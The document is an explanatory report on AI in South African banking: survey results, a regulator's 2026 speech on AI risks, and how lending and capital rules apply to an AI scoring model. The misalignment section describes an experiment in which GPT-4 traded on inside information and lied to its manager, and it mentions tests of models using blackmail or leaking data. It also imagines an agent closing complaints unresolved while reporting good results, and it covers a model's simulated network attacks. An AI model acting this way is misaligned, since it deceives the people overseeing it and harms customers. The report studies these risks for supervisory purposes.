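The regulators did publish separate results for banks on who is accountable for AI, and these give a better impression. Ten of the 11 banks held the business units that use the AI accountable. Eight apparently had a central AI committee, and eight held senior executives accountable. About six (55%) named the board, compared with 29% of all AI users surveyed. Only two seem to have had an ethics officer. Banks therefore look better organised than the sector as a whole, although about five apparently did not hold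 the board accountable.

The survey report gives the share of users with no method for explaining their models' decisions as 21% in its text but 34% in its chart. The 34% figure must be right, because the separate results for banks, insurance and investment imply that about 66 firms had no method. That is already 30% of the 220 users, before counting payment providers, pension funds and lenders.

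Only one of the 11 banks had no method for explaining its models. Seven used feature importance, which ranks the inputs that matter most to a model, and six used SHAP, which divides a single prediction among its inputs. For example, feature importance might show that income usually counts most in a bank's lending model, while SHAP could show that a particular applicant was rejected mainly because of two missed payments. A bank that had only feature importance would struggle to tell that applicant why they were rejected.

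The 34% also needs a qualification, because the question was about machine learning and these methods suit models that score or classify things. They are little help with an assistant that drafts e-mails, so a firm that uses only that kind of AI could reasonably have none of them. The figure would be worrying if it described firms that price insurance or reject borrowers, but the published results do not report those firms separately.

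Mawson also reported that the regulators see a "disconnect" between firms' principles and their practice. Nine in ten firms consider data privacy an important ethical issue, but only 48% have ethical guidelines for AI. The 90% was predictable, because ticking a box marked "data privacy" takes no effort. South African law already obliges firms to protect personal information, so many will have a privacy policy that never mentions AI. Few firms have ethics officers, but this is also weak evidence of neglect, since a firm can give that work to its compliance department.

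Based on these results, the regulators encourage institutions to use recognised explainability methods, set up governance for their models and tell customers when AI affects a decision about them. The survey report is research and imposes no duties. ITLawCo, which sells advice on AI governance, interpreted the recommendations as a signal that "mandatory model governance" was coming, and it may be right.

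### "Not yet deeply embedded" or "already embedded"?

The regulators have since cited the survey in support of two statements that seem to conflict. In May, Tshazibana (2026) cited it in *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector* to support the view that AI is "not yet deeply embedded across South African financial institutions", though some types of institution used AI. In December, the FSCA cited it as confirming that AI is "already embedded in material functions across the financial system".

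Tshazibana's statement holds if one counts institutions. Nearly nine in ten respondents did not use AI, and half of the 220 that did planned to spend less than R1 million on it that year. A South African financial firm picked at random in late 2024 would probably have been a small investment business or broker that did not use AI.

The FSCA's statement is about functions, and a few large firms can perform most of a function. The five largest banks hold about 90% of the sector's assets. The 11 banks that reported using AI held about 90% of assets or more if they included all five, and about 10% or less if they included none. The answers are anonymous and the regulators did not weight them by size, so a rate of 52.4% fits both cases. In a speech on the South African Reserve Bank's website, Tshazibana named the four largest banks as leaders in AI, which suggests that the first case is much closer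 to the truth.

So the two statements can both be true, and the FSCA's is more relevant to a supervisor concerned with the stability of banks. But parts of it go further than the survey. The FSCA's examples of embedded AI include fraud detection, credit decisions and pension administration. The evidence for fraud detection is good. The survey mixed current use with plans for credit decisions, and ITLawCo concluded from the same results that high-stakes uses such as credit scoring remained tentative. The survey found three funds using AI for pension administration.

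"Embedded" can also mean that a bank could not easily do without the AI, but no survey question tested that. A chatbot that a bank could easily switch off counts as use, and so does a fraud model without which the bank would have to stop card payments or accept heavy losses.

### What has changed since 2024

The survey answers were two years old when the regulators based their discussion paper on them. Generative AI has since become much better and far cheaper, and South African banks have moved on to AI agents. If the banks that planned to adopt AI by the end of 2025 did so, 13 banks, or 62% of respondents, now use it, and at least one of the other eight probably does too.

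More recent evidence is patchy but points the same way. The consulting firm EY surveyed 12 South African banks and insurers and found that all the banks among them had introduced generative AI, either fully or in a limited launch. The sample includes fewer banks than the regulators' survey, and EY describes the institutions as leading ones, so the finding does not show that every bank in the country has done the same. EY also advises companies on AI. Still, its finding is hard to reconcile with only half of the country's banks using AI.

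At the FSCA's 2026 conference, a panel chaired by a Microsoft executive described AI as already part of customer service, fraud detection and internal operations, while governance, skills and regulation struggled to keep up (Moodley, 2026). Moodley's report gives no new figures on how many banks use AI or which decisions they let it make.

The Prudential Authority could get those figures fairly easily. It has only 26 banks to survey, so it does not need a sample, and it can require them to answer. Ten questions would be enough, and one official could read all the replies in a week. The first questions would cover which decisions about customers AI makes without human review, who supplies each model, and how long the bank could operate without it.

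## The chief executive's account of AI risk in May 2026

On 8 May 2026 Tshazibana, who heads the Prudential Authority, explained the regulator's thinking on AI in a speech at the University of Johannesburg. The speech was the fullest public account of that thinking until the discussion paper came out in December. She began with what she called the "Mythos moment".

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the Prudential Authority's April communication on AI-accelerated attacks. According to the South African Reserve Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in June, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to the model so that they could start fixing the flaws, but did not release it to the public.

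Tshazibana said there was still no independent verification of all these claims. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published an assessment of Mythos on 13 April. In its test, Mythos had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, ending in full control of the system. It completed every step in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model. The test did not cover the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos had found in real software, so Tshazibana was right that some claims remained unverified, but the evidence that Mythos could carry out an attack was stronger than she implied.

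Access has widened since then. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which cybersecurity organisations can apply to use, and Claude Fable 5.2, a generally available version of the same underlying model with strong safeguards.

South African authorities responded quickly to the first Mythos model. The Prudential Authority issued its communication within weeks, and in June the South African Reserve Bank judged that operational vulnerability had "risen materially", largely because of such models. But South African banks were at a disadvantage because all of the roughly 50 early partners came from advanced economies. A bank in Johannesburg benefits when a partner repairs an operating system the bank uses, but none of the partners was likely to check payment software that the bank had written itself or bought from a local firm.

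### Where the five categories come from

Tshazibana sorted the risks of AI into five categories, taken from the Financial Stability Board's framework for monitoring AI: third-party dependencies, cyber risks, model risks, market correlations and misalignment (AI that does not behave as its operators intend). She gave misalignment more prominence than the Board's 2024 report on AI, which concentrates on the other four and covers misalignment more briefly.

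Her list of AI risks had changed in less than a year. In August 2025 she addressed an online forum for central bank governors from eastern and southern Africa. That speech, *Leveraging artificial intelligence (AI) from a South African perspective* (Tshazibana, 2025), drew on the same 2024 report but listed regulatory non-compliance and reliance on limited data sources instead of model risk and misalignment. She mentioned biased and opaque models as risks to individual institutions. On misalignment, she said only that generative AI might deviate from its original intent.

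### Suppliers, cyberattacks and faulty models

Tshazibana extended the regulator's existing concern about concentration risk to AI. She argued that only a handful of companies can train and run the models, so nearly every bank that uses them depends on an outside supplier. Her reasoning is sound, but she gave no figures specific to AI suppliers.

In its June review, the South African Reserve Bank warned that a failure at a shared supplier could bypass the separate defences of several large institutions. It called this a tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also warns that cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers amplify operational risk.

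The only statistic Tshazibana gave on cyber risk was an 86% rise in reported cases of digital banking fraud in South Africa from 2023 to 2024. She did not name a source, but the figure probably comes from the South African Banking Risk Information Centre, the banks' own crime-information body, which publishes fraud statistics every year. The figure is weak evidence about AI. It can include cases in which a criminal tricked a customer with an ordinary phone call, and it can rise because more people bank on their phones or report fraud. The period it covers also ends more than a year before the release of Mythos.

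The June review has more relevant evidence. Attackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a software flaw in 2018, but only about 20 hours in early 2026. The South African Reserve Bank presents this as an effect of AI, but AI can explain only part of it, because 2018 was years before AI models could write working attacks. The review also says that attempting a sophisticated multi-step attack now costs about US$80. That figure is per attempt, successful or not, and appears to come from a study of models older than Mythos.

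On model risk, Tshazibana said that AI models hallucinate, that they may be biased, and that even their creators do not fully understand how they work. She said that institutions must be able to explain their decisions, and so need to understand "the AI's decision trees". A decision tree is a simple model that a person can read like a flow chart. Large language models, the kind behind most chatbots, do not contain decision trees, so a bank that uses one cannot meet this expectation literally. The bank can instead test how the model behaves, or use a simpler model for decisions that it has to explain.

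Tshazibana cited no case of a faulty model harming a bank, but banks have lost money on bad models for decades. More worryingly, she said in her August 2025 speech that most financial institutions lacked the expertise to review their own models. The annual report describes banks' management of model risk as maturing. Both statements could be true, because the report's finding came from banks that use their own models to set capital, while she was talking about financial institutions in general.

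In that speech she also asked what happens when a banking group develops a model centrally and its foreign subsidiaries use it. For example, a group might train a fraud model on South African customers and then use it in Zambia, where people pay in different ways. The model might block many legitimate payments, and the subsidiary's managers might not know enough about it to work out why.

### A bank run by AI agents

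Market correlation means many investors or depositors do the same thing at the same time. If many funds use similar AI models to trade, they may all sell the same bond in response to the same news. The price then falls further, which can trigger more selling. Tshazibana warned that with AI, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

Her example was Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank whose depositors withdrew an average of $4.2 billion an hour during a run in 2023. She acknowledged that social media, not AI, triggered the run. She then asked her audience to imagine that an AI managed everyone's deposits and had been told to keep the money as safe as possible.

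If a false rumour about a bank's losses appeared online, human depositors would hear it at different times, and many would ignore it or wait for the bank's reply. AI agents that check the news every minute could all read it within five minutes. Moving money takes an agent almost no effort, while leaving it in the bank might cost the customer a great deal, so an agent told to be as safe as possible would move the money even if it judged the rumour to be probably false. As the bank's systems slowed under the load, other agents might treat the delays as confirmation of the rumour.

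The main rule meant to help banks survive a run is the liquidity coverage ratio. It divides a bank's liquid assets (cash and assets it can sell quickly) by the net amount it expects to pay out over 30 days of stress. At 100%, the liquid assets would last exactly 30 days at the expected pace. The South African Reserve Bank put the banking sector's ratio at 157.3% in the first quarter of 2026. The table shows how long liquid assets would last at that ratio if the 30 days of outflows came in less time and then continued at that faster pace.

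| Time in which 30 days of expected outflows leave | How long liquid assets last |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 47 days |
| One week | 11 days |
| One day | 1.57 days, or about 38 hours |
| One hour | 94 minutes |

This calculation is not a forecast. It assumes that a bank can sell its liquid assets immediately and gets no help from the central bank. It also uses a sector average, and some banks will have a lower ratio.

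The table also leaves out how much money could leave in total. Suppose a bank has R100 billion in deposits and expects R10 billion to leave in a stressed month. At the sector's ratio, it holds R15.7 billion in liquid assets. The bank could pay if AI agents controlled a tenth of the deposits and withdrew them all within an hour, but not if they controlled a fifth. The danger therefore depends on how much money agents control and how similar their instructions are, as well as how fast they act.

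Speed matters mainly because it leaves the authorities less time to act. Most of the money would probably go to other South African banks, and those banks or the SARB could lend it back. But they would first need to judge whether the bank was sound, which is hard to do within a few hours.

As a remedy, Tshazibana suggested in August 2025 central bank lending that is agreed in advance and starts automatically when certain triggers are met. This would be fast enough, but an automatic trigger could not easily distinguish a sound bank hit by a false rumour from one that had lost its capital, and the central bank might not recover its loan to the second. She did not repeat the idea in May, although her example of a run by AI agents was the best argument for it.

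Simpler protections could also help. A bank could limit how much an agent may transfer in a day, much as banks limit transfers through their apps. It would have to set the limit well before a crisis, since a sudden limit would look like a sign of trouble. South Africa also insures deposits of up to R100,000 per customer at each bank, so an agent looking after R40,000 would have little reason to move it.

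The bank run is Tshazibana's most vivid example, but it has the least evidence. She gave no indication that South Africans were already letting AI agents manage their deposits. Still, the regulator doesn't need to wait for a run to ask banks how many of their customers use such agents.

### AI that acts against its operator's intentions

As an example of misalignment, Tshazibana cited AI that used inside information and lied about it to its human operators. She also mentioned tests in which models used blackmail or leaked confidential information to complete a task. She presented the inside-information case as a documented example, separate from the tests, but it appears to come from an experiment too. In 2023 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job as a trader. The model traded on an inside tip and then gave its simulated manager a false reason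 for the trade.

Such experiments show that a model can behave this way under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work at a bank. A more likely and more mundane problem is that an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints by the end of the month might close them without resolving them. Its reports would show good results until customers complained again.

Regulators abroad have since turned to the same problem. In June the Financial Stability Board urged firms to set guardrails for AI agents that act with limited oversight, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). TechCentral's *Regulators fear AI could trigger the next banking crisis* (2026) reports that by October, bank regulators in the United States and Europe were scrutinising AI risks, including rogue agents, more closely.

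The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI does. Tshazibana questioned whether these people would catch problems or would be "just sitting there to keep regulators happy".

She had good reason to ask. Suppose an employee has to review 400 AI payment decisions a day, and the AI gets one in 200 wrong. The employee has little more than a minute for each decision, and only about two a day are mistakes. After a few weeks, it would be natural to approve everything.

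A bank can measure whether such a check works by adding 20 deliberately wrong decisions to the queue each month and counting how many the employee catches. If the employee catches only five, the bank needs a different safeguard, such as a firm limit on what the AI can pay out. Tshazibana did not propose such a test, but it would answer her question better than a policy requiring a person to review every decision.

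### The central bank's different emphasis

The South African Reserve Bank's June *Financial Stability Review* covers AI more narrowly than Tshazibana did a month earlier, concentrating on cyberattacks and saying little about bias, explainability or misalignment. This is partly because the review assesses threats to the whole financial system, and a biased lending model at one bank can harm thousands of applicants without threatening that system.

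The review also covers a risk that Tshazibana left out, a sudden fall in the share prices of technology companies. Enthusiasm for AI had pushed these prices up, and a fall could hurt investors around the world. The South African Reserve Bank considered this less important for South Africa than cyberattacks. The local stock market returned 37.8% in 2025 mainly because of gold and platinum, so it was less directly exposed to a fall in AI shares.

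AI became more prominent in the central bank's assessment between November 2025 and June 2026. The November review discussed the share prices of AI companies and introduced a category for risks from new financial technology, but it flagged only crypto assets and stablecoins in that category, according to Moonstone's *SARB adds crypto and stablecoins to new financial-stability risk category*. In June 2026 the central bank named frontier AI as a main reason for the rise in operational vulnerability, although it expected AI to worsen existing weaknesses in the near term more than to change the system's vulnerability permanently. The next review came out in late November 2026, and allAfrica's headline was about its warning that households were using up their savings (*Reserve Bank Sounds Alarm As SA Households Burn Through Domestic Savings*, 2026).

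### Who is responsible for the risk

Tshazibana's central principle was that responsibility for AI risk lies with "the humans who hold the financial service licence", not with the AI tool. In November, Spickett (2026) similarly argued in *Rogue AI is a governance problem for South Africa's banks* that the bank, not its AI vendor, is accountable.

Under this principle, a customer who loses money knows whom to hold responsible, and a bank can't excuse itself by blaming its software. The principle also covers future technologies, because it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. But companies hold most licences, so a bank still has to decide which of its people is accountable. Tshazibana said that in many cases no single executive was accountable for AI.

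Her doubt about human checks exposes a weakness in this principle. If reviewers approve whatever the AI proposes, the bank's responsibility mostly means that it pays for the damage afterwards. Having to pay gives the bank a reason to make the checks work, but only for mistakes that somebody is likely to discover. For example, a customer whose payment disappears will complain, but an applicant whom a faulty model wrongly rejects for a loan may assume that the bank was right.

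The principle is also little help with Tshazibana's bank-run example, because the agents in it work for the depositors, who hold no licence. A bank could manage its AI perfectly and still lose a fifth of its deposits in an hour because its customers' agents all followed similar instructions. To reduce that risk, the authorities would have to influence the companies that supply the agents, or change the rules for payments.

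She also expected institutions to ensure that the risks they had not discovered were too small to threaten their soundness. A bank can't measure a risk it doesn't know about, but it can limit the damage. For example, it could stop any AI agent from paying out more than R50,000 an hour without a person's approval. This would limit losses whether a hacker, a software fault or a badly worded instruction caused them.

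### The case against prohibition

Tshazibana argued that any safety gained by banning AI would be short-lived and that building capacity was safer. She said banks that adopt AI enthusiastically will probably win customers from slower ones, which makes adoption "irresistible". She had also noticed that staff are already experimenting with AI while their leaders "pontificate" about strategy. If a bank banned AI, some of those employees would probably keep using it on their own phones, where the bank could not see what customer data they entered.

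The chief executive compared AI to fire, which has destroyed whole cities but is still used for cooking, and said the answer was building codes and firefighting capacity. This is a convincing argument against banning AI in general, but a weaker one against banning particular uses, because building codes contain many prohibitions. A rule that no AI agent may move a customer's savings without the customer's consent would fit her comparison well.

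Tshazibana's remarks about competition also support common rules. She described AI adoption as an arms race in which institutions will feel pressure to move faster than is comfortable. A cautious bank may be right to fear losing customers if it waits. A limit that binds every bank removes that fear, which no bank can do alone. She accepted part of this argument when she said that the pressure was why regulators had to maintain "reasonable standards".

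### Information, skills and regulation

Tshazibana said the regulator's priority was to learn more about AI, which it did not yet understand well enough. She wanted to start with a shared way of classifying AI, separating systems that create content from those that carry out decisions, and low-risk uses from high-risk ones. Setting the price of a loan, for example, would need many more safeguards than summarising a meeting.

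Classifying AI by use is probably more helpful than classifying it by type. A model that scores loan applicants neither writes text nor moves money, so it fits poorly into either of the types she named, yet it can do more harm than a chatbot. A chatbot can also change type as soon as a bank lets it issue refunds.

She also wanted institutions to keep records of their models and how well those models perform. She wanted supervisors to require disclosure of how AI shapes important decisions. She suggested that countries develop common scenarios to study effects on the whole system, as central banks already do for climate change. One scenario might be the loss of a widely used AI model for two days.

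Skills were a problem for supervisors as well as banks. Tshazibana worried about firms sending the regulator AI-generated material that nobody had properly checked. The Prudential Authority also plans to use AI in its own analysis. If a bank's AI writes a risk report and the regulator's AI summarises it, a serious problem could be reported to the regulator without anyone at either institution reading about it.

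In her August 2025 speech, she went further and proposed direct links between central banks' AI systems and those of the institutions they supervise, for continuous monitoring. Supervisors could then detect a run or a failing model within minutes, but they would face the same difficulty as the employee with 400 payments to approve. The links would also give attackers a new route into both sides' systems.

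Tshazibana was cautious about writing detailed rules early, because strategies and frameworks would have to evolve with the technology. She pointed to the Intergovernmental Fintech Working Group, which brings South Africa's financial regulators together and runs "sandboxes", where firms can try out new products under supervision. A sandbox can test whether an algorithm scores borrowers fairly, but it is less suited to testing the risk of a bank run, which appears only when a large share of depositors use similar AI agents.

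In August 2025 the chief executive said that interim guidelines on responsible AI use were in development. In May 2026 she no longer mentioned them and promised a discussion paper instead. When the paper appeared in December, the regulators were still asking whether firms relied too heavily on a few AI providers, as van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*.

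## How the current rules apply to an AI lending system

In February 2026 five large banks told Moyo in e-mail interviews how they were using AI.

| Bank | Uses of AI it described |
|---|---|
| Standard Bank | Fraud detection, risk management, contact centres, writing and testing code |
| FNB (part of FirstRand) | Agents that complete whole tasks, as a trend across banks |
| Absa | Gathering and interpreting data for financial-crime investigators |
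| Nedbank | Credit assessment, early warnings about borrowers, debt collection |
| Capitec | Stopping suspicious payments, and an agent that works out why a customer is calling |

Nedbank, the most specific about lending, said AI was improving its credit assessments by adding to its traditional models rather than replacing them. Johan Maree of FNB wrote that AI agents could handle tasks "from loan adjudication to dispute resolution", but did not say that FNB lets them decide on loans. Maree also cited a figure that about 45% of South African banks had each set aside more than R30 million for AI in 2026. In the regulators' survey, 45% of the banks using AI had planned to spend that much in 2024, so Maree's figure probably comes from that survey and is misdated.

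At the end of June, 72% of Standard Bank's staff were active users of generative AI and the bank had approved 87 uses, according to *Standard Bank staff are ‘active’ GenAI users* (Mzekandaba, 2026). It is extending AI in payments and lending (ITWeb, *Standard Bank transitions to AI-enabled organisation*, 2026). *Inside Standard Bank's multi-model AI bet* (TechCentral, 2026) identifies the bank's platform as Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models. The accounting firm PwC also found the major banks looking to AI for better credit decisions, according to *SA banks put AI value under the microscope* (Malinga, 2026).

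A bank that uses a rented model to decide on personal loans is therefore a realistic case, although none of these accounts shows how many loan decisions AI makes without human involvement.

### A loan application and the duties it triggers

Suppose a bank rents a scoring model from a company that runs it in Germany. A customer uses the bank's app to apply for a three-year loan of R40,000. The bank sends the company the customer's income, recent transactions and credit-bureau record, and the model returns the estimated chance that the customer will default. If the estimate is above 12%, the bank's software declines the application without an employee looking at it.

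| Step | Main duty | Who enforces it | Evidence the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the system | Due diligence, sound contract, tests before use | Prudential Authority; also the FSCA for the IT standard | Risk assessment, contract, test results |
| Using the score to set capital | Prior approval | Prudential Authority | Model documents, code, validation report |
| Checking affordability | Fair and objective assessment | National Credit Regulator, tribunal and courts | Each applicant's income, expenses and debts |
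| Scoring applicants | No unfair discrimination | Equality court | The model's inputs and their effects |
| Declining automatically | A chance to respond, with enough information to do so | Information Regulator | Reasons for the decision, and the customer's reply |
| Explaining a refusal | An answer when the customer asks | National Credit Regulator and courts | The request and the answer |
| Handling a failure | A report within 24 hours if the incident is material | Prudential Authority and FSCA | How and when the bank classified the incident |

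The IT standard and the 2018 cloud directive govern the purchase, which counts as offshoring because the servers are in Germany. Neither the standard nor the directive requires the Prudential Authority to approve the model itself.

### When the model needs approval

The bank needs the Prudential Authority's approval if it uses the model to help calculate its credit-risk capital. This applies only to banks on the internal ratings-based approach, which use their own models. Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the risk weights, so a given personal loan gets the same weight whether a clerk or an AI model approved it.

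| How the bank uses the AI score | Approval needed? |
|---|---|
| It screens applicants, and the regulator's weights set capital | No |
| It screens applicants, and a separate internal model sets capital | Not for the AI model |
| It becomes an input to the internal capital model | Yes, as a change to that model |
| It supplies the default estimate used to set capital | Yes, as a new model |

The Prudential Authority's *Implementation roadmap for the Basel III post-crisis reforms* (2025) sorts model changes connected with the current Basel reforms into four tiers. The lowest tier includes retiring a model, and the highest is for building or rebuilding one. Changing an input variable can fall into the third tier if it has a material effect. For the top two tiers, the bank must submit the model's code, masked data (records that hide customers' identities), development and validation documents,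 and the minutes of the committee that approved the change. Its chief risk officer must sign the application.

An AI company may well refuse to hand over its code. This gives the bank a reason to keep the rented model out of its capital calculation, since the regulator would examine it more closely if it were included. But under the Basel rules, a bank's internal ratings must play an essential role in approving credit, so the bank could not easily replace them with a rented score.

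The AI model can also make the bank's approved capital model less accurate. If the bank uses the AI model to lend to many more people with irregular incomes, the capital model will be estimating defaults for borrowers unlike those in its past data. The bank may then have to recalibrate the capital model, even though the AI model needed no approval.

### Affordability is a separate test

The National Credit Act governs lending to consumers. Section 82 in Acts Online's *National Credit Act, 2005* (2005) lets a lender choose its own assessment model, as long as the result is "fair and objective" and consistent with the minister's affordability regulations. This is stricter than the Act Parliament first passed, which is on the South African Government's website. Under that text, for ordinary loans, the National Credit Regulator could publish only guidelines, which bound a lender only if the tribunal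 imposed them on it for repeated or customary failures.

A default score cannot replace an affordability assessment. Suppose the customer earns R12,000 a month after tax, spends R7,000 on necessities and repays R4,000 on other debts. At 25% interest, the new loan would cost about R1,600 a month, but the customer has only R1,000 left. The model might still predict repayment, because the customer has never missed an instalment and would borrow from relatives to avoid missing one. The bank therefore has to compare income with expenses, whatever the score.

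If a bank lends without doing an assessment, a court can declare the loan reckless and cancel all or part of what the customer owes. If the bank does the assessment but makes a loan that will leave the customer over-indebted, the court can suspend the agreement and restructure the customer's other debts. During a suspension, the customer pays nothing on the loan, and the bank cannot add interest or fees.

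The bank has a complete defence if the customer did not answer its questions fully and truthfully and this materially affected the assessment. An AI system could weaken that defence if the bank uses it to read bank statements and never asks the customer about informal loans, because the customer would not have failed to answer anything.

### The limits on automated refusals

Data-protection law adds a separate restriction. Section 71 of the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (Acts Online, 2013) prohibits decisions that have legal or other substantial effects on a person if they are based solely on automated processing meant to profile that person. The section mentions creditworthiness as one subject of such a profile, so it covers the lending example.

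The Act nevertheless allows automated decisions about a contract if the customer's request is met, so the system could grant the full R40,000. If the bank declines, or perhaps if it offers only R25,000, it must take measures to protect the customer's interests. It must let the customer make representations (argue against the decision) and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so.

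The bank does not have to publish the model's code, but it could tell the customer that two missed payments and high existing debts had lowered the score. The customer could then reply that one of those payments was made on time. If the bank says only "you did not meet our criteria", the customer has nothing specific to dispute. The AI company may be the only one able to work out which inputs mattered, so the bank should ensure that the contract requires the company to provide this information.

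A decision can also be lawful if a code of conduct specifies suitable protections. The Information Regulator (2022), which enforces the data-protection law, issued such codes for members of the banking and credit-bureau associations. The codes cover automated decisions, and breaching them counts as breaching the Act's conditions for lawful processing. Banking Association South Africa's *Annual Regulatory Report* (2026) to the regulator includes complaint statistics and member banks' own attestations that they comply.

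Section 71 has two weaknesses for customers. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing and does not define how much human involvement exempts a decision. A bank might argue that having an employee approve 500 refusals an hour is enough, though a court may disagree. The section also doesn't require a person to consider the customer's representations, so a bank could run the corrected information through the same model and send a second automatic refusal.

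### Reasons for refusal and unfair discrimination

Under section 62 of the credit law, a customer can ask the bank to state in writing its dominant reason for refusing credit. The industry's guidance sets a low standard for the answer. Banking Association South Africa's *NCA credit agreements* warns that the reasons may not be explicit when scoring is automated, and that a bank may give general ones, such as "the overall credit score".

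That answer is nearly circular, because the customer wants to know why the score was low. An industry document cannot reduce a duty in an Act, so a bank that relied on the document might satisfy neither the credit law nor the requirement to explain the model's logic. A precise reason would also help the bank defend itself. Under section 60, as published on Acts Online, it may refuse credit on reasonable commercial grounds that fit its usual underwriting practices, but it would struggle to show that its grounds were reasonable if it didn't know what they were.

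The rules on discrimination are stricter. Section 61 of the credit law, also on Acts Online, bans direct and indirect unfair discrimination when lenders assess applicants, refuse loans or set the cost of a loan. The section lets a lender choose its own scoring model, but the model may not sort people by risk on any ground on which the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination, such as race, gender or language.

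A bank could discriminate indirectly by race even if it removes race from the data and neither it nor the AI company intends to discriminate. For example, a model might give lower scores to people who live in certain suburbs or receive wages in cash, and these facts can be closely related to race in South Africa. The bank's best defence would be evidence that the input predicts repayment and that no fairer input works nearly as well. That might not be enough, since the Act does not say that statistical accuracy makes a distinction fair.

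An applicant can go directly to an equality court or complain to the National Credit Regulator. If the complaint appears valid, the regulator must refer it to the court. The court may infer discrimination if the bank knew, or could reasonably have known, that the applicant was historically disadvantaged and then failed without good cause to answer a request for reasons. This rule applies more clearly to a bank that does not reply than to one that gives a vague reason, such as "the overall credit score".

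### Three months of wrong refusals

Suppose the AI company updates the model after eight months. The new version treats weekly wages as irregular income. Over the next three months, the bank declines 6,000 people whom the old version would have accepted.

The bank should have caught this fault before the update went live, because the IT standard requires it to test changes. But the app keeps working, so the bank may see no disruption to report. It may discover the fault only when an applicant asks for reasons and a careful employee notices that the system classed ten years of steady wages as unstable.

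The bank then has to correct the model and deal with that complaint. If weekly wages are more common among historically disadvantaged people, the bank may also face a discrimination case. But neither section 71 nor the credit law's provisions on refusals clearly requires it to find the other 5,999 people and reconsider their applications.

No single regulator would automatically see the whole failure. The National Credit Regulator might receive complaints about refusals, the Information Regulator might receive complaints about poor explanations, and the Prudential Authority might receive a question about change management. The bank is best placed to connect these reports, provided it keeps the model version, inputs, score and reasons for every application. With those records, it could rerun the 6,000 cases in an afternoon.

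### How a failure affects operational-risk capital

The formula that has set banks' operational-risk capital since July 2025 is in Acts Online's *Regulations relating to Banks*:

Required capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures the size of the bank's business. It adds three amounts, each averaged over three years: one for interest, leases and dividends, one for services, and one for financial gains and losses. The bank multiplies the first slice of the total by 12%, the next by 15% and the rest by 18%, then adds the results to get the business indicator component.

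The multiplier brings in past losses. The bank takes its average annual operational losses over ten years and multiplies them by 15 to get the loss component. In the Basel formula, the multiplier is then:

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The multiplier is 1 when the two components are equal, and it rises as losses rise.

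The Prudential Authority's *Operational risk conditions, interpretation, and completion of the form BA 400*, a proposed directive from November 2024, lets an individual bank use its own past losses to calculate its operational risk capital if it has a business indicator of at least R5 billion, ten years of good loss data and the regulator's approval. Smaller banks must use a multiplier of 1, which leaves past losses out of the calculation. Every banking group must do the same when it calculates capital for the group as a whole. The proposal also sets a floor for the multiplier. The floor fell from 0.95 to 0.90 in July 2026 and will fall to 0.85 a year later.

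The proposal applies 12% to the first R5 billion of a bank's business indicator and 15% to the next R145 billion. An approved bank with an indicator of R20 billion would therefore have a component of R2.85 billion (R0.6 billion plus R2.25 billion). The table shows the effect of an AI failure that costs this bank R100 million in compensation, legal fees and repairs, if its other losses and income stay the same.

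| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Business indicator component | R2.85 billion | R2.85 billion |
| Average annual losses over ten years | R150 million | R160 million |
| Loss component | R2.25 billion | R2.40 billion |
| Multiplier | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| Required capital | R2.66 billion | R2.71 billion |

The bank has to hold about R49 million more capital, and the loss stays in its ten-year average. (The proposal also sets a minimum of 12% of average gross income, but if that income was R20 billion, the minimum would be R2.4 billion and would not affect the result.) If the bank's average losses had been R110 million before the failure, the multiplier would have stayed at its 0.90 floor and the required capital would not have changed.

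Replacing 40 loan officers with a rented model does not directly change this requirement, because the business indicator excludes staff costs and fees for outsourced IT. If the model helps the bank lend more, the bank's interest and fee income may rise. For the bank in the example, every R100 million this adds to the indicator would add about R15 million to the component. The new loans would also need credit-risk capital.

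The formula also leaves out the most likely costs of a bad lending model. The regulations list model errors among operational losses, but a loan that goes unpaid because the model underestimated the borrower's risk normally counts as a credit loss. The bank records no loss for the business it gives up by refusing good customers. The 6,000 wrong refusals would therefore not affect operational-risk capital until the bank had to compensate somebody or pay for repairs.

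Supervisors can act before a bank makes a loss. Under the Prudential Authority's *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2021), a directive to all banks, they can require more capital from a bank that manages its operational risk badly. They could do so, for example, if they found that the bank never tested model updates.

### What no current rule clearly requires

Most AI governance practices have some basis in existing rules, but the rules usually do not require them.

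| Practice | Nearest current rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Ban on unfair discrimination in lending | A duty to test for it |
| Register of AI systems | Inventory of IT assets | A duty to label AI or record what it decides |
| One accountable executive | Board responsibility and a senior head of IT risk | One person who answers for the lending model |
| Independent validation | Rules for capital models, and tests of new IT systems | Separate validators for a model that only screens applicants |
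| Human review of refusals | Right to make representations | A duty to have a person consider them |
| Telling applicants about AI | Right to information about the decision's logic | A clear duty to tell them before they apply |

Fairness testing is the most important gap in the rules, because people whom a model wrongly rejects seldom find out. A bank that never tests its model can break the discrimination rules for years without knowing. Testing is difficult because comparing refusal rates by race requires knowing applicants' race, which the bank may not have recorded and which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The bank could test the model on a sample of volunteers instead, but they may not resemble its other applicants. A rule on testing would need to specify what data banks may use.

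A register would be much easier to create, because the bank already has to list the model in its IT inventory and would only need to add columns for the supplier, the decisions the model makes and the date of its last test. Without these columns, the bank might list the model as "scoring software" and be unable to tell a supervisor how many of its lending decisions involve AI.

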